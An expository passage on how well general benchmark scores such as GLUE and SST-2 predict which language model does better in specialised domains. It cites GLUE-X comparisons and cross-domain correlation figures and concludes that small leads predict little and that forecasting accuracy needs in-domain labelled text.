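Ranking studies test the choice leaderboard readers make when they take the model with the higher score. They are limited by the models and data they use. GLUE-X covers 19 general models from the BERT era, and its correlations could be lower among models specialised for different fields or among those at the top of a leaderboard. The outside data also tends to resemble the general test, since researchers need the same labels in both. For SST-2, the outside data was more reviews, not bank reports or bug reports, where the labels mean something different.

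Carefully designed pretraining studies change one thing at a time, so they can show why one model does better in a field. They can't show how well a general score would have guided the choice of model unless the researchers also report general scores for the same models. Their results also depend on the chosen tasks. For example, a legal model looks very useful on CaseHOLD but seems to offer almost no benefit on contract clauses.

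Both kinds of study show that a large lead on a general test usually carries over to similar text, but a small lead predicts little. RoBERTa-large beat BERT-base on every GLUE-X task, with a 4-point lead on reviews. A half-point lead on SST-2 did not predict the better model in six of the 20 close pairs, and RoBERTa-base's 3-point lead on GLUE nearly disappeared on biomedical and legal text.

Across 14,000 combinations of models and domains, Calderon and colleagues found that, within a task, a fine-tuned model's score in a new domain correlated more strongly with the score it would have had if trained there than with its score in the old domain. For entailment, the rank correlation was 0.82 with the score after training in the new domain and −0.28 with the old-domain score. For sentiment, the difference was smaller, 0.42 against 0.28. Each correlation covers pairs of domains for a single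 model, so these figures don't measure whether models rank the same way in different domains. They do mean that forecasting accuracy in a new domain requires some labelled text from that domain.
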